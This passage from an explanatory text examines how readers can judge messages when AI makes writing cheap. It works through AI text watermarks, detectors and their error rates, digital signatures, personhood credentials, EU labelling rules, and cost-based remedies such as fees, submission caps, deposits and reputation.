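Desyatirikov also tested from the outside whether Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 carried the watermark that the company said it did. A published test that doesn't need the key found nothing in ten attempts, possibly because the watermark skips any sequence of words that has already appeared. The test asks the model to copy a phrase from the prompt, so if text in the prompt counts as having appeared, the test examines only unmarked words. A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable's word choices and almost none in two related models that Anthropic had not yet marked.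 The result was still inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused some versions of the test much more often than others. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of the same size. After Anthropic marked the two related models, one of them showed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

Readers therefore depend on whoever holds the key. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists a detector in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. OpenAI also restricts its detector to approved applicants. The newspaper editor could probably get access to Anthropic's, but most employers could not. Each company has its own key, so the editor would need a detector from each. If she ran five, each with a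 false alarm rate of 1 percent, about 5 percent of human texts would set off at least one.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose the editor thinks there is an even chance that a machine wrote the email. If the detector catches 80 percent of machine-written emails, finding no mark should lower her estimate to 17 percent. But if half of the people who use AI choose an unmarked model or rewrite the result, the detector catches only 40 percent, and her estimate should fall only to 38 percent.

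### What a flag is worth

Commercial detectors such as Pangram work without any company's key. They look for habits of phrasing that are more common in AI text than in human text. Anthropic mentions that AI models tend to use the word "quietly" and sentences that deny one thing to assert another. Such a detector can cover many companies' models, including open ones. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the newsletter site Substack has built Pangram's detector into its service.

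Watermark detectors and style detectors make false alarms for different reasons. People don't know the watermark's secret key, so their writing matches it only by chance, and the company can calculate roughly how often that will happen. A style detector may flag the same person repeatedly because people share habits of phrasing with AI, so running it on three of her essays doesn't amount to three independent tests.

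Many of an accurate detector's accusations can still be wrong if few texts are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of AI texts, flags 1 percent of human ones, and checks 10,000 texts. If 30 percent of the texts are AI-written, it flags 2,850 of those and 70 human ones, so about 98 percent of its flags are right. If only 2 percent are AI-written, the same detector flags 190 of those and 98 human ones, so only 66 percent of its flags are right. The table repeats the calculation with the detection rates that OpenAI reported for its watermark.

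| Share of AI texts the detector catches, with 1% false alarms | Flags that are right if 30% of texts are AI-written | If 2% are |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 66% |
| 80% (OpenAI, 200 tokens of psychology) | 97% | 62% |
| 17% (OpenAI, after changes to a quarter of the words) | 88% | 26% |

A school that suspects one pupil in fifty of using AI should therefore treat a flag as a reason to talk to the pupil, not as proof. It can also raise the threshold for flagging a text. In the earlier example of a 200-token text, a threshold of 4 still catches about 59 percent of unedited watermarked texts. If 200 of the 10,000 texts are watermarked, the school would find about 118 of them and could expect fewer than one false alarm, provided the formula's false alarm rate holds. Anyone who intends to punish people for using AI should prefer this higher threshold, even though it misses more watermarked texts.

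The error rates a seller reports for its detector may not apply to a particular channel, because they depend on who writes there and about what. An organisation can measure the false alarm rate by running the detector on texts it received before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. If the detector flags none of 299 such texts, the organisation can be 95 percent confident that the rate for texts like those is below 1 percent. It should repeat the test separately for groups that might write differently, such as people writing in a second language. To measure how many AI texts the detector misses, staff can generate samples with current models and edit them as an ordinary user would.

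People aren't a reliable substitute, since the recruiters in the Dutch experiment did no better than guessing.

### Showing who sent a message

If the doctor in the example exists and works at the hospital, the editor should care much more about whether she sent the email than about how she wrote it. The editor can check this by calling the hospital on a number she already has. When messages arrive too often for phone calls, digital signatures let anyone check who sent a file and whether it has changed.

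The signer's software creates a pair of keys, one to keep secret and one to publish. In a toy version of a common method, the doctor publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Her software condenses the email into a short number called a digest, in this case 4. It raises 4 to the seventh power to get 16,384, divides that by 33 and attaches the remainder, 16, as the signature. The editor's software raises 16 to the third power to get 4,096, divides that by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. That matches the digest, so the signature is valid. If someone alters a sentence on the way, the digest will almost certainly change and the check will fail.

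Anyone can work out the secret 7 in this example, because 33 is 3 times 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has been able to split into their factors. A language model can easily imitate the doctor's style, but that doesn't help it produce her signature.

The editor still has to know that the published key belongs to the doctor. The doctor might have given it to her in person, or the hospital might vouch for it with its own signature. Anyone who steals the doctor's secret key can sign as the doctor, and so can a software agent that the doctor allows to use it. A signature therefore proves that someone with access to the key approved exactly this text. It doesn't prove that the doctor wrote the text or that the text is true.

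Knowing the sender still helps a great deal, because the editor can't judge the bias of someone she can't identify. Once she knows the email came from the doctor, she can ask what the doctor has seen and whether the doctor has anything to gain. The doctor also can't easily disown the message, so she has something to lose if it is false.

Camera makers, makers of editing software and AI companies share a standard called C2PA for images and other files. A program that follows it attaches a signed note recording how the file was made. Anthropic adds such a note to image files that Claude makes or processes, and anyone can read it with a free checking tool. The note shows that Claude was involved but doesn't identify the user. A camera's note can show that a photograph has not changed since it was taken, but the photographer may have staged the scene, and a newspaper may print the picture under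 the wrong caption.

These notes are easy to lose. Anthropic warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove them. OpenAI therefore uses both C2PA and an invisible watermark on its images. Text pasted into a web form has no file to hold a note, so AI companies put the mark in the words themselves.

How much a reader can infer from a missing signature depends on how consistently the sender signs. If a hospital signs every public statement, an unsigned one in its name is suspicious, just as silence was from Milgrom's salesman. A missing signature is only weak evidence if the hospital signs some statements and not others. An organisation that worries about impostors should therefore sign everything and say publicly that it does.

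### Counting people without naming them

Suppose the editor receives forty more emails about the water. She would take forty independent complaints seriously, but one person with a chatbot can write forty emails in different styles and send them from forty new addresses. She needs to know that the emails came from forty different people, but not who those people are.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to establish where a message comes from. A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one. The proposal relies on two things AI couldn't do at the time: appear in person at an office and break good cryptography.

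To get a credential, a person goes to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is real and hasn't already received one. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it. When she later uses a website, her phone combines the secret with the website's name to make a pseudonym. It also sends a mathematical proof that the pseudonym comes from a certified secret, without revealing the secret. The test with the red and green balls gives an idea of how this is possible, since the colour-blind woman becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which is red.

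A toy calculation shows how the limit of one account per person works. Suppose the person's secret is 7 and the newspaper's site has the number 5. Her phone raises 5 to the seventh power and divides by 23, and the remainder, 17, is her pseudonym there. If she tries to open a second account, her phone will produce 17 again and the site will turn her away. On a site with the number 7, the same calculation gives her the pseudonym 5. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly work back from the pseudonyms to her secret or tell that they belong to the same person. A site can also allow each person, say, three posts a day by including the date and a number from one to three in the calculation.

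The issuer may know who holds a credential, but in a well-designed system it doesn't learn where the holder uses it. A site may still recognise the holder from her internet address, her payment details or what she writes. If every site starts asking for a credential, speaking anonymously may become harder, especially for people who don't trust the issuer to have built the system as it promised.

Some people will also be unable or unwilling to get a credential. They may lack identity documents or a suitable phone, live far from an office, or object to a scan of their face or eyes. If the newspaper counted only emails with credentials, it would hear less from these people, who may have the worst water. It could offer another route, such as a visit to its office, but that would take staff time and need its own limit.

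Issuers would hold a lot of power. An issuer could refuse credentials to its critics or cancel the ones they have. It could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and the privacy that protects real users would make the fake ones hard to find. Publishing the number of credentials in each district would help a little, because outsiders could compare the counts with the census. Having several issuers reduces each one's power but loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare records, one person may be able to open five accounts.

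People can also rent out their credentials. If a thousand people will each lend theirs for $5, a campaign can use a thousand credentials for $5,000. That is still much more than a thousand ordinary email addresses would cost, so the credential discourages some abuse. An issuer could make renting harder by requiring a face scan at every use, but this would sacrifice some of the privacy that made the credential attractive. A scan also wouldn't stop someone from having an AI write everything she posts. Credentials can support the claim that forty people were willing to endorse a complaint about an illness, but not that forty people fell ill.

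### What European law requires

Until 2026, AI companies largely decided for themselves whether to mark text. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires them to. Under the clause, which the United Nations University quotes, the output of systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content" must be marked and detectable. Organisations that publish such text have a separate duty.

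| Duty that applies to text | Who has it | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Mark generated text so that software can detect it | Providers of AI systems launched from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same | Providers of older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Visibly label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Organisations that use AI to produce it | 2 August 2026 |
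| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 |

The label is unnecessary if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that uses AI to draft an article on the water supply can publish it without a label if an editor checks it first. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that organisations that do need a label can't rely on the provider's hidden watermark instead. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It adds that organisations don't have to label what they published before the rules applied.

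In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to move the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but it did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Some companies may have thought the amendment gave them more time to meet those duties too.

The Act doesn't prescribe a particular watermark. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). By Anthropic's count, about 190 organisations have signed it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final code calls for watermarks in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many emails, reviews and comments are shorter than that. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed the threshold with major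 providers because marking can harm the quality of very short texts.

The companies have complied in different ways. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe. It has also added marks to its older models, though the mark may be unreliable in some of them if a developer changes certain settings. OpenAI chose to mark eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, and lets developers elsewhere switch the mark on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarks and their detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

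Article 50 does little to help people who read applications or letters. The duty to label applies to organisations and professionals, so a resident who uses a chatbot to write to the council doesn't have to mention it. A job applicant's letter isn't published to inform the public, so it needs no label either. Either text may carry a hidden mark, but the recipient usually can't test for it.

### What readers do with a label

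Visible labels saying who or what wrote a message seem to have little effect on how persuasive it is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026) describes an experiment in which people read messages about public policies. Each participant saw a label attributing the message to AI, a label attributing it to a human, or no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

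Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, so they hadn't simply ignored the labels. They may have judged the reasons on their merits, which makes sense for reasons they could check. But they apparently didn't allow for how easily AI could have made an equally strong case for the other side.

Earlier experiments are less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. The gap was largest when the comparison label named a human expert, so part of it may reflect respect for experts rather than distrust of machines. In another experiment, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice, so people may think less of AI text and still be influenced by it.

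A label may affect whether people read a message more than how they respond to it. Uuk's newsletter cites Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. The experiment on policy messages couldn't detect this effect because its participants had agreed to read whatever they received. An organisation that labels AI text should therefore expect fewer people to read it, without relying on the label to protect those who do.

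### Asking for the right kind of evidence

The editor can now match each question about the water story to the evidence that would answer it.

| What she wants to know | Evidence that helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the doctor send this email? | A digital signature or a phone call to the hospital | Whether the doctor is right |
| Has anyone altered this photograph of brown tap water? | A signed C2PA note from the camera | Where the tap is |
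| Did forty people complain? | Personhood credentials or forty phone calls | Whether they saw the problem themselves |
| Did a machine write the email? | A watermark test, if she has access to one | Whose facts they are |
| Is the water contaminated? | A laboratory test | Nothing that provenance could settle |

Whether a machine wrote a text matters most when the writing itself is the point. A teacher who sets an essay wants the pupil to practise writing, and a friend wants an apology that took some thought. Even then, watching someone write is better evidence of who wrote the text than testing it afterwards.

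For most other purposes, knowing that AI wrote a text is a poor guide to whether to believe it. A lie that an impostor wrote without AI would pass every test for AI. A watermark also can't distinguish a text that Claude invented from one that it translated, because Claude chose the words in both cases. If a doctor wrote her report in Spanish and had Claude translate it into English, every paragraph of the translation would carry the watermark, although all the facts are hers. AI-written text can also be correct. The AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP is as certain as a proof can be, and dozens of the reports that an AI scanner sent to the curl project described real faults.

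A mark should count against a message only to the extent that bad messages are more likely to have one. Suppose half of a foundation's applicants are capable, and that 60 percent of the capable ones and 70 percent of the others use AI. If the foundation learns that an applicant used AI, the chance that the applicant is capable falls only from 50 to 46 percent. Rejecting everyone who used AI would exclude 60 percent of the capable applicants.

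Such a policy would also make the marks less useful. Most people have no reason to remove a mark that does them no harm. Once readers hold marks against senders, everyone has a reason to run their text through a model that doesn't add marks, and people trying to deceive will be among the first to do so. The marks would then remain mainly on messages from people who had nothing to hide or didn't know their text was marked.

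## Making false or worthless messages cost their senders

An editor who knows that forty real people sent her forty emails still has to find the time to read them. Gans (2024), in *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, models this decision. The reader can't tell before opening a message whether it is good, so she has to go by the average. If p is the chance that a message is good, v is the value of a good one and c is the cost of reading, and bad messages are worth nothing, she should open a message only if

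pv ≥ c.

With a value of 100 and a cost of 10, at least 10 percent of the messages have to be good. If she receives 100 messages and 30 are good, reading them all costs 1,000 and brings her 3,000. Now let AI multiply the bad messages by ten. She has 730 messages, about 4 percent of them good, and reading them all would cost 7,300 for the same 3,000. She stops reading, and the 30 good senders lose their reader although their messages are as good as before. Even four times as many bad messages would have been enough to stop her. (Gans keeps the share of good messages fixed, so the flood is an extension of his model.)

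AI can also lower the cost of reading. If a summary cuts it from 10 to 4, the editor needs only 4 percent of the messages to be good, so the pile is just worth opening again. In Gans's model, senders can bear a cost to make their messages easier to read. As AI lowers that cost, senders with something valuable to offer are the first to find it worthwhile, so readers gain. Readers can lose again once senders of worthless messages do the same. In a blog post on low-quality AI content, Gans adds that the cost of communicating had mostly kept out bad content, so bad content benefits most when the cost falls.

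Academic conferences are receiving such a flood. ICLR (2026), a machine learning conference, received 19,525 submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of about four per reviewer. It received 60,000 submissions for the 2027 meeting, according to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. The same reviewers would have to write about 13 reviews each to give every paper as many reviews as in 2026. *Position: Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming (2026)*, which examines ICLR and NeurIPS, a similar conference, reports that the average rating of a full pool of submissions fell from 5.44 to 5.14 as the pool grew.

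### Paying to send, or paying for being wrong

The editor could reduce her pile by making senders pay, either for every message or only for those that turn out to be false or worthless. Fearon (1997) drew this distinction in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* for governments that want a rival to believe their threats. A government can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. It can also tie its hands with a public threat, which does its leaders little harm unless they back down and their own public punishes them.

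In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon noted that the model's reason for ruling out bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real crisis.

Honest senders and liars pay the same fee to send a message, whether or not the message is true. If being believed is worth 100 to both, both will pay a fee of 90 and neither will pay 110. A fee can separate senders only if they differ in how much they gain from each message. A penalty for false claims falls mostly on liars, so it can meet Spence's condition that a signal should cost less for the better type, here the honest sender.

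### Postage and fees

Spammers gain very little from each message, so the first proposals for electronic postage targeted them. In *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor suggested making a sender's computer solve a moderately hard problem before it could deliver a message. One of their problems uses square roots. In a toy version, the sender's computer must find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. It has to search for the answer, 5, but the recipient's computer can check it with one multiplication, since 25 is 23 plus 2. With very large numbers, finding the answer takes far more work than checking it.

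If each message takes ten seconds of computing, someone who sends forty emails a day won't notice. A spammer who sends ten million a day will need more than 1,100 computers running around the clock. But Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, point out that spammers can do the computing for free on hijacked machines. Ten seconds of computing also won't deter someone who hopes to win a grant with a single AI-written application.

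Charging money avoids the problem of free computing and makes people more selective. Loder and colleagues describe an experiment with email stamps in which senders who had to pay sent fewer messages, especially when they paid for each one. But recipients didn't treat the postage as a sign that a message was valuable. They may have been right, because a fee can keep out the wrong people. If a resident would gain 5 from having the council read her letter and a developer's campaign would gain 50, a fee of 10 deters the resident but not the developer. Loder and colleagues prove that a flat tax on messages can't remove the less useful senders if they also gain the most from sending. In an interview with BU Today, Van Alstyne predicted that charging bulk mailers for direct access to inboxes would reduce fraudulent email but increase unsolicited advertising.

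IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a $100 fee per submission for the AI conference's 2026 meeting and set the proceeds aside for reviewers. A paper was free if none of its authors appeared on any other submission, so a newcomer with one paper paid nothing, while a laboratory whose members shared authorship of ten papers paid $1,000.

The conference received 6,342 full submissions and accepted 858 papers, according to GI's *IJCAI 2026* (2026). Its programme chair gave the fee some of the credit for limiting submissions. myhuiban's *Conference Information*, a third-party listing, puts the previous year's total at 5,404, which would make the increase about 17 percent. ICLR's submissions grew by about two thirds between its 2025 and 2026 meetings, so the fee may have slowed IJCAI's growth. The evidence is weak because the two IJCAI totals may cover different kinds of submission,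 and the conferences may have grown at different rates even without the fee.

Someone could also use the exemption to avoid all fees by inventing fifty authors and giving each of them one paper, so the organisers need to know that the authors are real. *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) opposes any fee, arguing that a low one deters nobody and a high one excludes researchers without a wealthy institution. It proposes that researchers instead pay with credits earned by reviewing other people's papers.

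### Limits on how much one person can send

Most organisations that have responded to the surge in submissions have capped them instead of charging fees. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (闻乐, 2026). Since October 2026 it has allowed each person two submissions a month. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began limiting grant applications a year earlier, according to Ohio State University. One researcher had sent more than 40 applications in a single round, according to the agency's notice as cited in *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* (Almeida, 2026). AI conferences such as AAAI and AISTATS also limit submissions per author.

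| Where | Limit |
|---|---|
| arXiv, since October 2026 | Two submissions per person per month |
| NIH, since September 2025 | Six applications per lead researcher per year |
| STOC 2027 | Five papers per author |
| AAAI 2027 | Ten papers per author |
| AISTATS 2027 | Twelve papers per author, or three for those with no earlier paper at certain conferences |
| ICLR 2027 | Twenty papers per author, and only one without a qualified reviewer among its authors |

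When the number of messages is capped, sending one uses up a chance to send another. A researcher who has written five papers but can post only two will probably post the best two, and she can judge her own papers with less effort than a moderator can. arXiv strengthens this incentive by counting rejected submissions towards the limit. But a person who has only worthless papers gives up nothing by sending two of them, so a cap reduces the number of bad messages but doesn't separate good senders from bad ones.

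A cap on messages per sender helps more when fewer people send the bad ones. If seven people sent the editor's 700 bad messages, a limit of two each leaves 14, and more than two thirds of her remaining messages are good. If 700 people sent one each, the same limit removes none of them.

ICLR's experience fits the second case better. Its submissions tripled despite its caps, perhaps because the caps ruled out few papers. According to the figures ICLR published to justify them, fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before. About 20 percent of papers had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40 percent of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. The one-paper limit could therefore have removed at most about 8 percent of that year's submissions. But ICLR expected the share to be much higher in 2027, and nobody knows how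 many papers it would have received without the caps.

ICLR admits that its rules have drawbacks. Papers without a qualified reviewer among their authors were about half as likely as others to succeed in full review, but many were excellent. The rule also encourages qualified reviewers to sell "gift authorships" on papers they didn't work on.

Other caps are too new to judge. arXiv's rule is two months old, and Jones reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (2026) that it has intensified the debate over how to protect the scientific literature. The American Journal of Political Science followed in November with its *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026), which cites the many research tasks that AI can now help with.

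### Deposits that the reader can keep

Loder and colleagues proposed an "attention bond" for email. A reader sets a price, and a stranger who wants to reach her has to deposit that amount. After reading the message, she decides whether to return the deposit or keep it. She will almost certainly return a long-lost friend's deposit and keep a spammer's. People she already knows don't have to pay.

The proposal uses what senders know about their own messages. A sender who has to risk money has a reason to judge whether his message is welcome, which a filter can only estimate from the outside. Deposits can sometimes do better than even a filter that never makes a mistake. Suppose a message is worth 8 to its sender but reading it leaves the reader worse off by 2. A perfect filter would block it, but if the reader can keep a deposit of 3, she gains 1 and the sender gains 5.

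But a reader who can keep deposits has a reason to ask for too much. Suppose strangers' gains from reaching her are spread evenly between 0 and 10, each message costs her 2 on average, and she keeps every deposit. A price of 2 would cover her costs, and 80 percent of strangers would write. She earns most by charging 6, at which only 40 percent write. The combined gain to both sides then falls from 3.2 to 2.4 per potential message. Loder and colleagues also show that a selfish reader may charge good senders more than bad ones if the good ones have much more to gain. They mention giving forfeited deposits to a charity or the government as a possible remedy.

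The blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice predicted that the scheme would cost billions of dollars to build and become a constant source of fraud. Lim (2008) argued in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers might make it infeasible. If a spammer controls a victim's computer and payment account, the victim loses the deposit. An AI agent with permission to spend its owner's money creates a similar risk, so the owner should limit what it can stake.

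### How large a bond has to be

An attention bond depends on whether the reader liked the message, but a bond meant to deter false claims has to depend on whether the claim turned out to be true. Suppose being believed is worth 100 to a sender, who keeps that benefit even if someone later exposes the claim. The receiver checks a quarter of claims at random. An honest sender is mistakenly wrong 10 percent of the time, while a dishonest one is wrong 80 percent of the time.

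The honest sender loses the bond on 2.5 percent of claims (a quarter of 10 percent) and the dishonest one on 20 percent. With a bond of 500, the dishonest sender expects to lose 100, which cancels the benefit of being believed. The honest sender doesn't reach that point until the bond is 4,000. Any bond between 500 and 4,000 therefore keeps out the dishonest sender and lets the honest one in. If V is the value of being believed, q is the share of claims checked, and h and d are the honest and dishonest senders' error rates, the bond B has to satisfy

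V / (qd) < B < V / (qh).

| Situation | Bond that deters the dishonest sender | Bond that also deters the honest one |
|---|---|---|
| Being believed is worth 100, a quarter of claims checked | 500 | 4,000 |
| One in twenty checked | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| Being believed is worth 1,000, a quarter checked | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Being believed is worth 1,000, one in twenty checked | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| As in the first row, but one verdict in five is wrong | 588 | 1,538 |

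The receiver should choose a bond near the bottom of the range. At 600, an honest sender expects to lose 15 per claim and keeps a gain of 85, while a dishonest one expects to lose 120. At 3,900, the honest sender would gain almost nothing, and a small misjudgment of the error rates would drive her away.

As checks become rarer, the bond needed to deter lying grows in exact proportion. This is useful when AI has made claims much easier to produce than to check, because a receiver who can check only a fifth as many can ask for a bond five times as large. Senders' savings limit how large the bond can be, and no bond will deter lying if the receiver never checks.

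In the first four rows, the upper limit is eight times the lower one because the dishonest sender is wrong eight times as often. No bond works if being believed is worth more than eight times as much to a dishonest sender as to an honest one. If it is worth 1,000 to a fraudster and 100 to an honest sender, deterring the fraudster takes a bond above 5,000, but the honest sender leaves at 4,000. The receiver then has to check more reliably, reduce what a fraudster can gain, or find a way to require different bonds from the two.

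A bond also affects people who are honest but unsure. With a quarter of claims checked, a bond of 1,000 deters anyone who thinks their claim has more than a 40 percent chance of being wrong. Doubling the bond lowers that threshold to 20 percent. A consultant who isn't sure of a figure may therefore check it before sending the report, which saves the receiver the work. When senders can choose the size of their bonds, they can show confidence in a claim by posting a large one.

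### Warranties, lawsuits and bets

A warranty works like a bond that the seller doesn't have to deposit. Suppose a careful software supplier's product fails 5 percent of the time and a careless one's fails 40 percent of the time. A promise to pay the buyer 1,000 after a failure then costs the careful supplier 50 on average and the careless one 400. If buyers will pay 200 more for a product with that promise, only the careful supplier gains by making it. Buyers usually notice when a product fails, so checking is easy. But they may take less care of a product under warranty, so suppliers often exclude damage that the buyer causes.

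Legal liability poses the same threat to senders who never offered a warranty. A court decides whether the claim was false and how much the sender owes. Going to court is slow and expensive, and the court can't collect money the sender doesn't have. A judgment for 5,000 does little to deter a firm with assets of 300, and a victim can't sue a sender whom nobody can find. Insurance also weakens the threat if the insurer pays the damages and charges everyone the same premium. If premiums depend on the risk, a reader can learn something about a sender from what the insurer charges.

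Public bets suit forecasts, which usually involve no product to return and no law to break. Someone who says she is 90 percent sure that a bridge will open by June should be willing to risk $90 to win $10, since at those odds she would break even on average. If she privately thinks the chance is only 60 percent, she expects to lose $30 on average. That won't stop her from bluffing if being believed is worth $100 to her. At the same odds, she would have to risk more than $300 for the bet to deter her.

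The reader also needs to know about the sender's other bets. A contractor who publicly bets that the bridge will open on time and privately makes an equal bet that it won't has nothing at stake. Someone who places many bets can also advertise only the ones she won.

In a prediction market, people bet on a question by trading contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 60 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is 75 percent expects to make 15 cents by buying, and anyone who thinks it is 50 percent expects to make 10 cents by selling. Their trades move the price towards reflecting what they know and how much they are willing to stake on it. A long AI-written comment about the event doesn't directly change the price, though it can still persuade people who trade.

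A sender may be willing to lose money on the market if moving the price persuades people. Suppose the bridge has an even chance of opening on time, and the contractor can push the price from 50 to 80 cents by buying 10,000 contracts at an average of 65 cents. It pays $6,500 and expects to get $5,000 back. If the higher price helps it win work worth $100,000, the expected loss of $1,500 is a small advertising expense.

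If other traders know that the true chance is lower and have enough money, they can profit by selling to the contractor until the price falls again. Manipulation is therefore easiest in small markets on obscure questions. Readers can guard against it by checking how much people have traded and using an average price over several weeks instead of the latest one. Whoever runs the market can require large traders to disclose their positions and exclude people who control the outcome, so that the contractor can't bet on a delay it could cause.

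### Senders with too much money or too little

A single bond works well only if being believed is worth about the same to every sender, but rich senders will often pay much more for the same influence. If a property company values the council's belief at 10,000 and a resident values it at 100, deterring a dishonest company takes a bond above 50,000, while an honest resident stops submitting once the bond reaches 4,000. The council can reduce this problem by tying the bond to what the sender stands to gain, for instance by setting it at a percentage of the development's value. It can also set the same limit on submissions for every sender.

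People with little money face a different obstacle. An honest resident would lose an average of only 15 on a bond of 600, but she must have the 600 available and be able to bear the small risk of losing it. The council could exempt each person's first submission or accept a deposit from a local association willing to back her. People could also use credits earned through useful work, such as reviewing, instead of cash, though this favours those with free time.

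A foundation can also hold back the last fifth of each grant until the project delivers what the application promised, which doesn't require applicants to pay anything in advance. This discourages them from promising too much, but it does little to reduce the number of applications, because applicants who don't win a grant lose nothing.

Some conferences ask authors to risk their reputations instead of their money. ICLR publishes every paper with its authors' names after review, including rejected ones, and STOC will publish all the papers it receives for 2027. People without money can still submit, but the risk is greatest for those with a good reputation to lose. In a survey reported in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), about 45 percent of respondents wanted to deter very poor submissions even if some legitimate authors stayed away, while 38 percent preferred to keep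 the legitimate submissions.

### Verdicts that are wrong or come too late

Bonds work less well when the verdicts on who loses them are less accurate. If one verdict in five is wrong (last row of the bond table), an honest sender loses the bond after 26 percent of checks instead of 10 percent, and a dishonest sender after 68 percent instead of 80 percent. The range of useful bonds shrinks from 500–4,000 to 588–1,538. If verdicts are no better than chance, no bond can separate honest senders from dishonest ones.

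The parties can avoid many disputes by agreeing on the test before anyone deposits money. For a vague claim such as "the town's water is unsafe", they can specify which laboratory will test which taps, by what date and against what legal limit. Whoever judges the claim should not receive the forfeited money. If the curl team could have kept a reporter's deposit, for example, it would have had a reason to call a mediocre vulnerability report worthless. A sender who disputes a verdict could pay for a second opinion and get that money back if the first verdict was wrong.

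Stakes can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. In Fearon's model, leaders who tie their hands find it harder to back down, which helps make their threats credible but also makes war more likely. Similarly, a consultant who will lose 2,000 if a figure is wrong has a reason to defend it even after she discovers the error. The receiver can weaken that incentive by returning most of the bond to anyone who corrects a claim before the check.

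A forecast for 2040 is hard to back with a stake. If money can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a bond of 1,000 that pays no interest for 14 years costs an honest sender about half its value, even if the forecast proves right. Prediction markets have the same problem. A contract that is certain to pay $1 in 14 years is worth only about 51 cents today, so its price would make a sure event look like an even bet. Paying interest on deposits solves this problem, but the sender may still have retired, died or gone bankrupt before the result is known.

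The receiver can ask instead for a claim that will resolve sooner. An engineer who predicts that a new type of battery will dominate the market by 2040 can usually say what she expects it to cost in two years, and she can post a bond on that figure. If she is right, her 2040 forecast becomes more credible, but only to the extent that it depends on the same reasoning. If she can't name anything she expects to see before 2040, the receiver can't hold her to her forecast until then.

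## Relying on track records and vouching

An engineer who has advised the same council for years doesn't need to post a bond with each report. If the council catches her lying, it will stop believing her, and she will lose the future benefits of its trust. Her reputation is what the council expects of her based on her record. Her reports can be credible even if they cost nothing to send, as long as she has enough future business with the council to lose.

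Suppose the council's trust is worth 10 to her in every period. A benefit in the next period is worth 0.9 times as much to her as the same benefit now, because she is impatient or because the relationship might end. Economists call the 0.9 her discount factor. Trust from the next period onwards is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90. If the council has an even chance of exposing a lie, and would never trust her again if it did, she loses 45 on average by lying. She will lie only when the lie would bring her more than that.

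If g is the gain from a lie, q the chance of exposure, v the value of trust per period and δ the discount factor, honesty pays while

g < qδv / (1 − δ).

| Situation | Future trust at risk | Lies she won't tell |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | Worth less than 45 |
| Trust is worth 20 per period | 180 | Worth less than 90 |
| She retires after two more periods | 17.1 | Worth less than 8.6 |
| The council exposes one lie in twenty | 90 | Worth less than 4.5 |
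| Under a new name, she would regain full trust after two periods | 17.1 | Worth less than 8.6 |

A council that knows when an adviser will retire should rely on her less as the date approaches, because she has less future trust to lose by lying. A stranger who writes only once has none to lose, unless other readers will hear about the lie.

### Building trust in order to spend it

Some senders are honest only until they can gain enough from a lie. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a receiver who is unsure of the sender's motives and can judge them only by what the sender does. Such a sender gains by building a reputation for reliability, and sometimes gains more by exploiting it. Even a sender who wants the receiver to make the wrong decision may tell the truth for a while. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), senders in models of this kind typically build trust first,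 then destroy it by exploiting it.

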